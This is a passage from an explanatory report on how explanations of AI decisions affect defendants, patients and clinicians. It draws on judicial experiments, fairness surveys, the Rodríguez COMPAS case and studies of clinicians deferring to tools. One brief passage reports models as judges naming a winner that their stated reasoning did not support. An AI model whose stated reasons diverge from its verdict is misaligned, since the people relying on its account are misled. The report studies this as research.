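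The first edition, from 2023, stated that judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. Under that approach, a defendant might never learn that the judge used a model. Some courts expect more disclosure from the people who appear before them. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C* describes a Caribbean Court of Justice rule that court users should, if the court asks, disclose their use of AI and explain how they checked its output.

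*AI Decision-Making and the Courts* (Bell, Bennett Moses and colleagues, 2026) gives Australian judges an overview of the tools and their effects on core judicial values. US federal courts received interim guidance in 2025 that cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI.

### Comparing models with judges

Experiments suggest that models and judges have different weaknesses. In 2016, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published a study in which US federal judges decided an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether a precedent supported him. Precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but they upheld the conviction at rates that differed by about 45 percentage points between the more and less sympathetic defendants. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o the same case in 2025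 and found that precedent had a strong effect on its decisions and sympathy had none.

This does not make GPT-4o a better judge, because the law sometimes leaves room for mercy. Other biases may also be stronger in models than in people. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models tended more strongly than people to see victims as morally better because they were victims, although a person's prestige influenced models less.

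*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested 20 model set-ups as judges and reports that models occasionally named one party as the winner when their reasoning supported another.

### Are human reasons any better?

Spamann and Klöhn also found that the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendants' characteristics. By the test used on language models, those reasons were unfaithful too. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described this problem in a 1977 paper. Shoppers choosing between four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none gave its position as a reason.

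Defenders of language models can therefore repeat the objection from Zerilli and colleagues that software should not be held to a higher standard than people. They can add that anyone can check a written rationale against the law and the evidence without knowing what produced it.

Checking the stated reasons works well for a ruling that another court will review on those reasons. The appeal court asks whether the evidence supports the findings and whether the law supports the result, and it can overturn the ruling if not. It does not need to know what went through the judge's mind. If a model drafted part of the ruling and invented a precedent, a lawyer can look for the case and find that it does not exist. A careful reader can also see from the text alone if the reasoning favours one party and the conclusion favours the other.

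The argument fails for a ranking across many patients. Suppose a model chooses one patient from each of 100 pairs of equally ill patients, and only one patient in each pair has a high-status job. For each patient it selects, the model writes an accurate paragraph about their medical needs. A reviewer could check every sentence and find no mistake, because either choice was medically defensible. But at the rate Gandhi and Balas measured, the model would select the patient with the high-status job only about 30 times, and the reviewer would have to count the choices to notice the pattern.

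Courts have the same problem when the law permits a range of outcomes, as it often does in bail and sentencing. Each ruling in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment might have survived an appeal, and only comparing the defendants revealed the effect of sympathy. Reviewing written reasons can show that a decision was lawful without showing that the court would have treated someone else the same way.

Language models do have one advantage over nurses here, because a hospital can have a model assess the same patient thousands of times, changing only the patient's sex. A nurse can't reassess a patient as if for the first time. Gandhi and Balas recommend running such tests before a hospital starts using a model and after every update. If the hospital published the results, patients could find out how often changing only the name and sex moves someone to a different triage level.

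## Do explanations help patients and defendants?

An explanation may help a person understand how a decision was made, see the process as fairer, trust the hospital or court more, or contest the decision and get a mistake corrected. Researchers often merge these outcomes, but a person can have one without the others. A Dutch defendant who read a clear account of OxRec, the probation tool with the swapped formulas, might have found it fair and trusted it while the software was miscalculating his score. A patient who comes to understand a triage cut-off may think it less fair as a result.

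Most of the evidence concerns perceived fairness, which is easy to measure because researchers can ask people about it. To find out whether explanations help people contest decisions, researchers would have to follow real cases, often for months.

### How much accuracy people would give up

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) analyses two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. In a citizens' jury, members of the public hear expert witnesses, discuss a policy question for several days and then vote. Each of these juries had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England in age, sex, ethnicity, education and employment. The jurors had to decide whether AI systems should give explanations even if that made the systems' decisions less accurate.

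In each of four scenarios, the jurors chose between three automated systems. System A explained its reasoning fully but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as an expert and could show which factors mattered, though not how. System C was more accurate than an expert and explained nothing. These are the combined votes of the 36 jurors:

| | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
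|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A (full explanation) | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| System B (partial explanation) | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| System C (no explanation) | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |
| Jurors who thought an explanation very or fairly important | 10 | 13 | 24 | 26 |

In the medical scenarios, jurors mainly wanted to save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. They had heard that most stroke patients never ask how doctors made the diagnosis. In the kidney scenario, one comment was "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". That is a good argument when the patient gets the kidney, but a patient who doesn't may well want to know why.

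In the criminal justice scenario, jurors thought an explanation could show an offender what to change and give officers something to discuss with him. Many also doubted that software could judge how likely someone is to reoffend. One juror considered accuracy less important because the data were "so subjective anyway". Others preferred system C because they thought it would protect the public better or remove the bias of individual officers.

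The difference between fields makes sense, because criminal cases are more adversarial than diagnosis and their predictions are harder to check. But van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of witnesses may have exaggerated it. The medical witnesses included a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker from a stroke charity. The criminal justice witnesses were experts who spoke as users of AI systems, so jurors did not hear from anyone affected by a risk score.

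*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* reports that the public values interpretability in AI but gives accuracy higher priority. In one of its experiments, participants read that more accurate AI is often less explainable, then used a slider to trade accuracy off against explainability.

Both studies therefore told people that they would usually have to give up some accuracy to get an explanation. Explaining how a model works does sometimes require this, although van der Veer and colleagues note that a simple model can be just as accurate. But a hospital could publish its reasons for choosing a cut-off of 15% over 10% without changing any predictions, so the votes for system C are no argument against asking for those reasons.

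### Do people understand what they receive?

Between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty finding, understanding or using the health information they need, according to research cited in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026). Many highly educated people also struggle with probabilities. Adding technical detail can make things worse, because overloaded patients tend to disengage and defer to the doctor.

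Ankolekar recommends telling patients the system's recommendation, its level of confidence and what that means in practice, where it is known to perform badly, and the alternatives. Hospitals should measure success by whether patients can then answer questions about these points. The invented letter to the woman who waited three hours might fail that test because it contains more than a dozen figures, and a tired patient might remember none of them. A hospital could put the 12% estimate, the 15% cut-off and the address for objections on the first page, and the error rates on a second page for her or an adviser to read later.

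Many studies only ask people whether they feel they understand, but someone can be confident that she understands a score and still be wrong about it. It would be more informative to change one fact about the patient and ask her what the tool would then recommend.

### Which explanations seem fair?

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) described fictional cases in which a computer turned people down for a loan or a promotion, charged them more for car insurance or treated them badly in some other way. It compared four kinds of explanation: a feature attribution, a counterfactual, a similar past case, and statistics about people of the same age, sex or income.

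In one online experiment, 325 people each judged 12 cases, with either the same kind of explanation throughout or none. The kind of explanation generally made no significant difference to how fair or deserved the decisions seemed. In a second experiment, 65 people saw all four kinds side by side, and their judgments clearly differed by kind. In particular, they thought the process less fair when the explanation was a similar past case than when it was a counterfactual. A patient or defendant usually gets only one explanation, so the first experiment is probably the better guide to what would happen in a hospital or court.

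Participants who said they understood the process also tended to call it fair, with a correlation of 0.40. But this doesn't show that understanding made the process seem fair, because people who like a decision may be more willing to say they understand it.

The researchers also interviewed 19 people as they read the cases. Some liked counterfactuals that included something the applicant could do, such as asking for a smaller loan. Several objected to any judgment based on statistics about other people, and no style of explanation could resolve that objection. One woman who saw a very precise threshold said, "I don't know why the cut-off is like that," and none of the four kinds of explanation would have included the reason.

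Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested the same four kinds of explanation on criminal justice data. They trained a simple model on the COMPAS records from Broward County and deliberately included race as an input. They trained a second version on adjusted data, which nearly eliminated the influence of race. Each of 160 online workers in the United States saw predictions for six defendants, with one kind of explanation, and rated how fairly the software had made the predictions on a scale from 1 to 7.

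On average, participants rated the adjusted version as fairer, but the third who considered race an acceptable or neutral input saw no difference. Counterfactuals were best at exposing cases where race had changed the prediction, but only for people who already objected to using race. General descriptions of how the model worked made it seem even fairer to participants who already trusted this kind of software. The same explanation can therefore raise some readers' opinion of a tool and lower that of others.

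Counterfactuals can also fail to reveal that a model uses race. Changing a defendant's race altered the prediction for only 23 people, all of them very close to the dividing line. It made no difference for another 992, so their counterfactuals would not have included race, even though the original model counted being Black against every Black defendant.

Background information may not change people's minds either. In the bail experiment by Lima and colleagues, some participants first read that courts had long discriminated against certain groups. Reading this had no effect on their opinion of an algorithm that favoured members of those groups, and it did not resolve participants' disagreement about who, if anyone, was disadvantaged.

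### Hearings and human judges

Explanations are only one part of a legal procedure, and people may care more about other parts. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked people in the United States to rate the fairness of invented bail, sentencing and consumer arbitration cases. The cases varied in whether the judge was a human or an algorithm, whether there was a hearing, and whether the ruling was interpretable.

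Participants thought proceedings before a human judge were fairer than those before an AI judge. A hearing improved the ratings of both, and interpretable rulings also narrowed the gap between them. People rated an AI judge that offered a hearing or a clearer ruling about as highly as a human judge who did not. In an exploratory analysis, the preference for humans seemed to come mostly from a belief that human judges were more accurate and thorough, and less from doubts about whether the AI judge had listened to the person or understood them.

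Real courts use risk scores to advise judges, an arrangement that *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested in two follow-up experiments with 7,651 participants. Adding a human judge who reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision closed the fairness gap completely among White and conservative participants and partly among Black liberals. The effect held even when the judge barely scrutinised the recommendation. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token human review makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

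That result is a reason for caution about every study of perceived fairness. If people rate a careless review as highly as a thorough one, a court could improve its ratings without improving its decisions. An article in The Nation (2026) argues that the feeling of fairness robot judges are meant to create would not last in practice, because the machines compute rather than deliberate. Neither experiment can rule that out, since the participants were reading about someone else's case and had nothing at stake.

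### Trust without understanding

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that people trust human decision-makers more than they trust AI. Between April and August 2025, Bosri and colleagues asked 777 people in the United States about prison sentences, health insurance, hiring and mortgages. In three of the four scenarios, participants significantly preferred a human decision to an automated one. They thought a person could consider context and things that data leave out.

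*Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (Westerbeek, de León and van Weert, 2026) analysed answers from 3,915 people in the Netherlands. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that more automated decisions in health care would be risky was 4.82, while average agreement that they would be fairer was 3.10. The strongest predictor of seeing them as fairer was confidence that doctors can tell AI-generated content from human work, but the link was weak (a standardised effect of 0.115). The link with respondents' own knowledge of AI was less than half as strong.

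Westerbeek and colleagues conclude that the public relies on clinicians to supervise the technology. Their survey question measures this indirectly, since a doctor could be excellent at spotting AI-written text and poor at questioning a risk score. But if the conclusion is right, a patient may accept a score because a doctor she trusts presents it, whether or not she understands the explanation.

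Even explanations that contain no information could increase trust. In a small laboratory study in 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people recommendations from a nutrition app. Some received a real explanation, some an empty one that only sounded like a reason, and some none. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. This result may not apply to decisions as serious as bail rulings, but a hospital that wanted fewer complaints could wrongly conclude from it that empty explanations are good enough.

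One reply is that people value reasons as a form of respect, as well as for any understanding or trust they bring. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, quoted in a 2022 article by Chen and colleagues, holds that legal procedures treat people "as though they had a view or perspective of their own". A court that gives a defendant its reasons acknowledges that he might have an answer to them. Similarly, some of the people whom Binns and colleagues interviewed found it impersonal and undignified for a computer to decide about someone, whatever the result.

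A 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley supports the idea that people value being heard for its own sake. Some students could comment on a work target before the experimenter set it, others could comment only afterwards, and a third group had no say. Students who could comment only afterwards still thought the procedure was fairer than students with no say did, although commenting beforehand had a larger effect.

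An institution could exploit this finding by inviting comments that it plans to ignore. The argument from respect doesn't justify this or empty explanations, because respect requires reasons that are true and that someone is prepared to reconsider. A hospital that gives a patient something that only sounds like a reason is trying to manage her feelings, which is disrespectful even if she never finds out.

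### Glenn Rodríguez

Glenn Rodríguez was a prisoner at the Eastern Correctional Facility in upstate New York. In 2016 the parole board denied him parole despite a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. An account reprinted in the AI Incident Database attributes the denial to a high score from COMPAS.

Rodríguez found a mistake in his COMPAS assessment. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reports in *Code of Silence* that the prison employee who filled it in had ticked "yes" on one question when the answer should have been "no". But COMPAS's maker kept the weights secret, so Rodríguez had no direct way to find out how much the mistake had raised his score, if at all.

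Rodríguez had been in prison long enough to know men with similar backgrounds, and some of them let him see their COMPAS results. One had the same answers as he did except on question 19, which contained the mistake. According to an extract on The Society Pages, a sociology website, staff then reassessed another prisoner who had a "yes" on that question, and changed only that answer. By Wexler's account, that prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

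This was strong evidence that question 19 mattered, though it did not prove that Rodríguez's score would fall as far. Nobody corrected his assessment, so when he went before the board again in 2017, he had the same score and had to argue for release despite it. This time the board granted him parole, and he left prison that May.

Different kinds of explanation would have helped him to different degrees:

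| If he had received | He would have learned | He would still have lacked |
|---|---|---|
| A list of his answers (which he had) | That question 19 was wrong | Any idea of how much it counted |
| A feature attribution | How much of his score the software credited to question 19 | The score he should have had |
| A counterfactual for question 19 | The score he should have had | The reasons for giving that score weight in a parole decision |
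| A justification from the parole board | Why the board used COMPAS and what it took a high score to mean | The effect of the mistake on his own score |

A feature attribution can badly understate the effect of a mistake in an input. In the two-input triage example, SHAP attributed 5 of the 70-year-old woman's 15 percentage points of risk to her fast heart rate. If the nurse had mistyped a normal heart rate, the correct risk would be 3%, which is 12 points lower. A prisoner who saw a small attribution could decide not to challenge a mistake that was decisive. The attribution equals the effect of correcting the mistake if the tool simply adds up points and the attribution uses the correct answer as its baseline, but outsiders could not tell whether COMPAS simply added up points.

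A counterfactual explanation would have given Rodríguez what he needed if he could have chosen the question. Software that searches for any change that would lower the score might have returned his age at first arrest. He needed someone to enter "no" and recalculate the score, which would have taken minutes and revealed none of the tool's weights.

A justification could also have helped him. If the board had stated that it refused parole above a certain score, he could have shown that question 19 might have pushed him above it, and asked why one box ticked by a prison employee should outweigh years of good conduct.

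### Have explanations led to corrected decisions?

None of the experiments and surveys above followed a real patient or defendant through a challenge, so they offer no direct evidence on this. The known cases offer little evidence either. Rodríguez's score did not change even after he showed that the mistake mattered. Outside investigators, rather than affected people using explanations, found the faults in OxRec and the care-management tool. The Kansas ruling in favour of John Walls gave him access to his assessment but did not establish any error in it.

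Corrections may be more common than these cases suggest. When a patient tells a triage nurse that the screen shows the wrong age for her, the nurse can fix it in seconds, and the record may never show that an explanation prompted the change. Hospitals and courts could count these corrections by logging why staff recalculated a score.

The success of a challenge also depends on what happens after the explanation. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) summarises research in which people thought a procedure fairer when they had a legitimate way to contest the result. The design of that process also mattered. In one study of social media platforms, users who wanted to appeal against the removal of their posts complained of unclear instructions, unanswered appeals and no way to reach a human.

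Patients and defendants also have very little time. A complaint that a hospital answers within 30 days may improve next year's cut-off, but it comes too late for a woman who is short of breath in the waiting room. She needs a nurse to check her again now. A defendant at a bail hearing needs his lawyer to spot the wrong entry and get a new score before the judge rules, perhaps within minutes. If there isn't time, he has to persuade the judge to give the score less weight.

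## Do explanations change how far clinicians defer to a tool?

Many patients never see an explanation, or get one too late to challenge the decision. They can still benefit if the explanation helps a clinician notice that the tool is wrong. The FDA's exemption for software that a clinician can check depends on this idea. Researchers have tested it by giving clinicians advice that is sometimes wrong, mostly using written cases or stored images rather than real patients.

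### A model that mistook old age for pneumonia

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and test results, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. On two cases without AI, they got 73.0% of the diagnoses right.

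They then saw six cases with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. For example, a biased model gave patients aged 80 or older a high likelihood of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

About half of the participants also received heat maps as explanations, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction. When the standard model detected pneumonia, the map might highlight the lung. The biased model's maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers considered these explanations obvious and expected participants to notice that something was wrong.

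The table shows how far accuracy moved from 73.0%, in percentage points:

| What clinicians saw | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Prediction and heat map | +4.4 | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the loss in accuracy from the biased model by 2.3 points, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a benefit at the top of that range would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. The biased predictions mainly led them to diagnose conditions that patients didn't have.

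A hospital that looked only at average accuracy might miss this. If a model behaved like the standard one for 90% of patients and like the biased one for the other 10%, average accuracy with heat maps would rise by 0.9 × 4.4 − 0.1 × 9.1, or about 3 points. But clinicians would become 9 points less accurate for the remaining 10%, who might all be over 80.

The study surveyed relatively young clinicians online. These clinicians decide on treatment, and specialists in reading X-rays might have understood the heat maps better. Later studies have tried explanations in words, and some have tested specialists.

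### Explanations in words

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

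Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone, 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors spot and correct the model's errors.

Their figures on deference only partly support that conclusion. The table shows how often a radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's. It uses the top diagnosis on the list and covers cases where the explanation and the diagnosis were both correct or both wrong.

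| What radiologists saw | Agreed with a correct diagnosis | Agreed with a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 30.4% |
| Ranked list with short reasons | 87.7% | 80.0% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses about as often (30.4%) as those who saw hardly any explanation (30.6%), so the reasoning does not appear to have helped them catch errors, although it looks much safer than the list.

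Better advice may account for much of the 7.2-point gain. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when the researchers asked it to reason step by step, and in 75% when they asked only for a diagnosis. That difference could raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to about 5 points, whether or not they read the reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still did better after they adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct. But it had no significant benefit when they kept only the cases in which all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong. They point out that this second test also drops the cases in which the model's help made the most difference. Each form of advice included only four to seven wrong diagnoses, and the forms did not all fail on the same cases, so the 80% for the list may partly reflect which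 mistakes it contained.

Other studies have linked written explanations to over-reliance. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Maxime Kayser and colleagues gave 85 clinicians chest X-rays with AI advice explained in text, with a heat map, or with both. Text alone led to significant over-reliance, and adding a heat map reduced it. Explanations were more useful when their quality matched that of the advice, so that a wrong diagnosis came with visibly wrong reasons. Clinicians lose that clue when a language model writes equally good prose for right and wrong answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) also reports both a benefit and a harm.

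### Doctors and lay people

In August 2026, Xuhai Xu and colleagues published two experiments on skin disease in *Nature Medicine*. In one, 623 lay people judged whether moles were cancerous. In the other, 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of identifying patients' skin diseases. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* lists four kinds of AI help the researchers compared: a prediction with a confidence level, similar images, heat maps, and explanations by a language model.

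The language model's explanations made the lay participants rely more on the AI. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was right, the explanations raised these participants' accuracy by 13.4%, more than a prediction alone did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanations and by 14.6% with a prediction alone. The explanations also often made people more confident in wrong answers.

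By contrast, incorrect AI help did not mislead doctors, according to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Their overall accuracy improved by 25.8% with a prediction alone and by 17.7% with a written explanation. The difference between the two gains was not statistically significant, although TechFeed, a Japanese news site, presents it as evidence that written explanations harm doctors. The explanations did help doctors match their confidence more closely to their accuracy.

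This result is more encouraging than Jabbour and colleagues', even though both studies tested clinicians. Perhaps primary care doctors can judge a rash on their own more easily than hospital doctors can judge an X-ray. The biased model also made systematic errors, which may have looked more plausible than ordinary ones.

### More deference is not better judgment

Some researchers consider an explanation successful if it makes clinicians accept more of a tool's advice. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians decided how to prescribe blood products before surgery, then decided again after seeing a tool's advice. They saw the advice alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and an interpretation in clinical terms.

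The weight of advice, where 1 means adopting the tool's answer, averaged about 0.50 when doctors saw the result alone, 0.61 with SHAP and 0.73 with the clinical interpretation. The most senior doctors gave the result alone the least weight, 0.34, but also reached 0.73 with the clinical interpretation. These are large increases in deference, but the study measured acceptance, not accuracy, so the clinical interpretation could have made the doctors better at recognising good advice or just easier to persuade.

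*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has a similar limitation. It acknowledges that it tested no wrong advice and that performance could suffer when a real tool makes mistakes. When all the advice is correct, an explanation that made people follow everything would score perfectly.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, an attitude to the tool, from reliance, how far the tool changes what someone does. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated gestational age from each of 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads. At least a day later they repeated the task with a model's estimates, and at least a day after that with both the estimates and explanations. Each explanation matched parts of the image to parts of images from the model's training data, much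 as a sonographer might remember a similar scan.

The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when participants saw the model's estimates, and to 14.3 when they also saw explanations. The second improvement was not significant, and practice could have produced it, because the explanations always came last. The weight of advice barely changed, from 0.65 to 0.71. Participants became slightly more confident in their own answers, but their trust in the model did not rise and may have fallen.

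Nicolson and colleagues judged whether reliance was appropriate by comparing the model's error with the error in the participant's first estimate. When the model was closer to the truth, moving towards it counted as appropriate and not moving counted as under-reliance. When the model was further from the truth, moving towards it counted as over-reliance. Reliance was appropriate 65.8% of the time without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference.

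This definition doesn't need a threshold for how close an estimate must be to count as correct, but it can give odd results. Suppose a sonographer first estimates 20 weeks, the model estimates 24 and the true answer is 21. The model's estimate is further from the truth than hers, so moving towards it counts as over-reliance, even if she changes her estimate to exactly 21.

Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. With explanations, one participant's rate of agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Four of the ten became less accurate. The participant whose accuracy fell most had found it "interesting seeing visually how the AI concluded" the length of the pregnancy. But participants who rated the explanations as helpful tended to improve.

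### Results across many studies

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of separate experiments, also suggest that explanations add little on average. Max Schemmer and colleagues found in 2022 that people made better decisions with AI predictions and explanations than on their own, but no better than with predictions alone. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, and that explanations made no significant difference to this. Most of the experiments in both analyses did not involve clinicians.

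*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

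In Spitzer and colleagues' study, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. Nicolson and colleagues' model had an average error of 9.4 days, compared with 14.3 days for clinicians who had its estimates and explanations. On both tasks, clinicians would have done better on average by following the tool every time. But a clinician who always follows the tool cannot catch a biased model, so a hospital that encouraged this would need another way to find the errors.

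### Why mistakes get through

Clinicians may treat an explanation as a sign that the tool is competent, without weighing its content. Spitzer and colleagues' results partly support this. When GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, radiologists agreed with it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% if it was wrong. With the other two forms of advice, however, wrong explanations reduced agreement, from 90.1% to 81.2% for the bare diagnosis and from 87.7% to 75.0% for the list. Lay people seem easier to impress, since those in the skin study found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

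Clinicians may also not look closely enough at explanations. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recorded where 19 intensive care doctors looked during simulated cases. Unsafe recommendations attracted more attention than safe ones, so the doctors seem to have noticed that something was wrong. But they did not look any more closely at the explanations, which were supposed to help them in that situation. Doctors who called the explanations useful did not spend more time looking at them than the other doctors did.

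Not looking at an explanation may be reasonable, because checking takes time. Suppose a triage tool is wrong for one patient in 20, and a nurse who studies the explanation for every patient, at two minutes each, catches half of the mistakes. She would spend 80 minutes for each mistake she catches. In a crowded emergency department, she might help more patients by spending that time examining them.

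Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this cost-benefit account in 2023 with 731 people who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to check and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. A heat map on an X-ray is harder to check than a highlighted path through a maze, because the clinician still has to work out what the coloured area shows. The sonographers took 17.2 seconds per image without explanations and 19.6 with them, which was not a significant difference, so they can't have done much extra checking.

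Expertise matters because someone who already has an opinion can compare it with the tool's reasons. VietNamNet's *AI y tế hỗ trợ chẩn đoán bệnh nhưng không thay thế* reports that the people in the skin study who relied most on AI were usually those who did worst without it. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that clinicians with less expertise considered a tool more helpful, even without an explanation. This is awkward for hospitals because a junior doctor on a night shift may need the tool most and be least able to question it.

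An explanation may also fail because it doesn't resemble the way clinicians reason. Sonographers usually estimate the length of a pregnancy by measuring the fetal head and consulting a growth chart. One participant in Nicolson and colleagues' study wrote that the heat maps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". Nicolson and colleagues suggest linking explanations to diagnostic guidelines instead, and in the blood-product study, clinicians accepted more advice when they saw reasons in clinical terms. But familiar reasons can also make wrong advice more persuasive. They should help most when a clinician can quickly check them against the patient, as when the tool cites a fever that the patient plainly does not have.

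### Deciding first

One alternative is to make clinicians commit to a view before they see the tool's. In a 2021 experiment with 199 lay people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such designs, which they called cognitive forcing. Depending on the design, participants had to choose an answer first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a hospital that chose its software by user satisfaction might reject them.

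In a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had some of them record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings. These radiologists agreed with the AI less often than the others did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They took no longer, but they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

Whether clinicians should form a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice depends on whether they more often trust wrong advice or ignore correct advice. In the skin study, people relied more on the AI when they saw its explanation before forming their own view, and VietNamNet reports that the researchers favour asking users for a diagnosis first. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved doctors' accuracy, while suggestions that arrived after doctors had formed a hypothesis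 made little difference. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that clinicians lost more accuracy by ignoring correct advice than by trusting wrong advice. If a tool is usually right, asking clinicians to decide first could lose more correct diagnoses than it saves.

A hospital also has to consider how harmful it is to ignore a correct warning and to follow a wrong one. Showing the warning early may be worth some over-reliance if the tool mostly catches emergencies that people miss, but if it mostly raises false alarms, having clinicians decide before they see the warning looks better.

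### Showing uncertainty

A tool could also show clinicians a confidence score for its advice, so that they know which advice to check. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores helped lay people trust an AI's predictions of someone's income more when they were more likely to be right, while feature attributions did not. But this did not improve people's decisions, partly because they had little knowledge to add to the AI's predictions.

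In 2025, Olya Rezaeian and colleagues published an online experiment in which 28 healthcare professionals diagnosed breast cancer with different amounts of explanation from an AI tool. High confidence scores increased their trust but led to over-reliance and lower accuracy. Low scores made them agree with the AI less and take longer to diagnose, which is roughly what a designer would want. Some of the explanations also increased stress.

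A confidence score therefore helps only if the tool rarely gives wrong answers with high confidence. The score would not have protected anyone from a model that diagnosed pneumonia with high confidence in every patient over 80.

### Keeping the two judgments apart

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes combining independent judgments by people and AI instead of using the AI as an adviser. One of its datasets comes from an experiment in which 37 dermatologists decided whether skin lesions needed a biopsy, with advice from a model that was right 83% of the time.

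In a simple version, a doctor and a model each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second doctor decides. Suppose each doctor is right 75% of the time (an invented figure), the model is right 83% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The first doctor and the model are both right in 0.75 × 0.83, or 62%, of cases and disagree in about 34%. The second doctor settles three quarters of the disagreements correctly, so

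overall accuracy = 0.6225 + 0.335 × 0.75 = 87%

That is better than either the doctor or the model alone, and nobody has to judge whether an explanation is convincing. The gain would be smaller in practice, because some lesions are difficult for everyone and errors are therefore often related. The hospital would also need a second doctor for a third of the cases. That may be practical for biopsies, but a triage nurse with a queue of patients is unlikely to have a colleague available.

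A tool still needs testing even when clinicians make independent judgments. Comparing the biased model's pneumonia predictions with the true diagnoses in patients over 80 would have exposed the bias without any clinician having to interpret a heat map.

### Telling clinicians about the trade-off

The explanations in all of these experiments concerned an individual prediction or recommendation, not the trade-offs behind it. The strep throat study came closest to explaining a trade-off, because one group also saw figures on how well the algorithm performed. The researchers had set those figures at levels they considered good enough for clinical use. All the advice was correct, so they could not test whether the figures helped anyone reject a mistake.

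Knowing the trade-off would probably change how far clinicians defer to a tool. In the invented letter from a European hospital, the triage tool caught 30 emergencies and missed 20 among the 880 patients it did not recommend for level 2, or one in 44. With a cut-off of 10% instead of 15%, it would have missed 10 among 800, or one in 80. A nurse who assumes that the tool errs heavily on the side of safety may relax when it recommends level 3. If she knew that it missed 20 of the 50 emergencies, she would have reason to look again at a patient who seems unwell.

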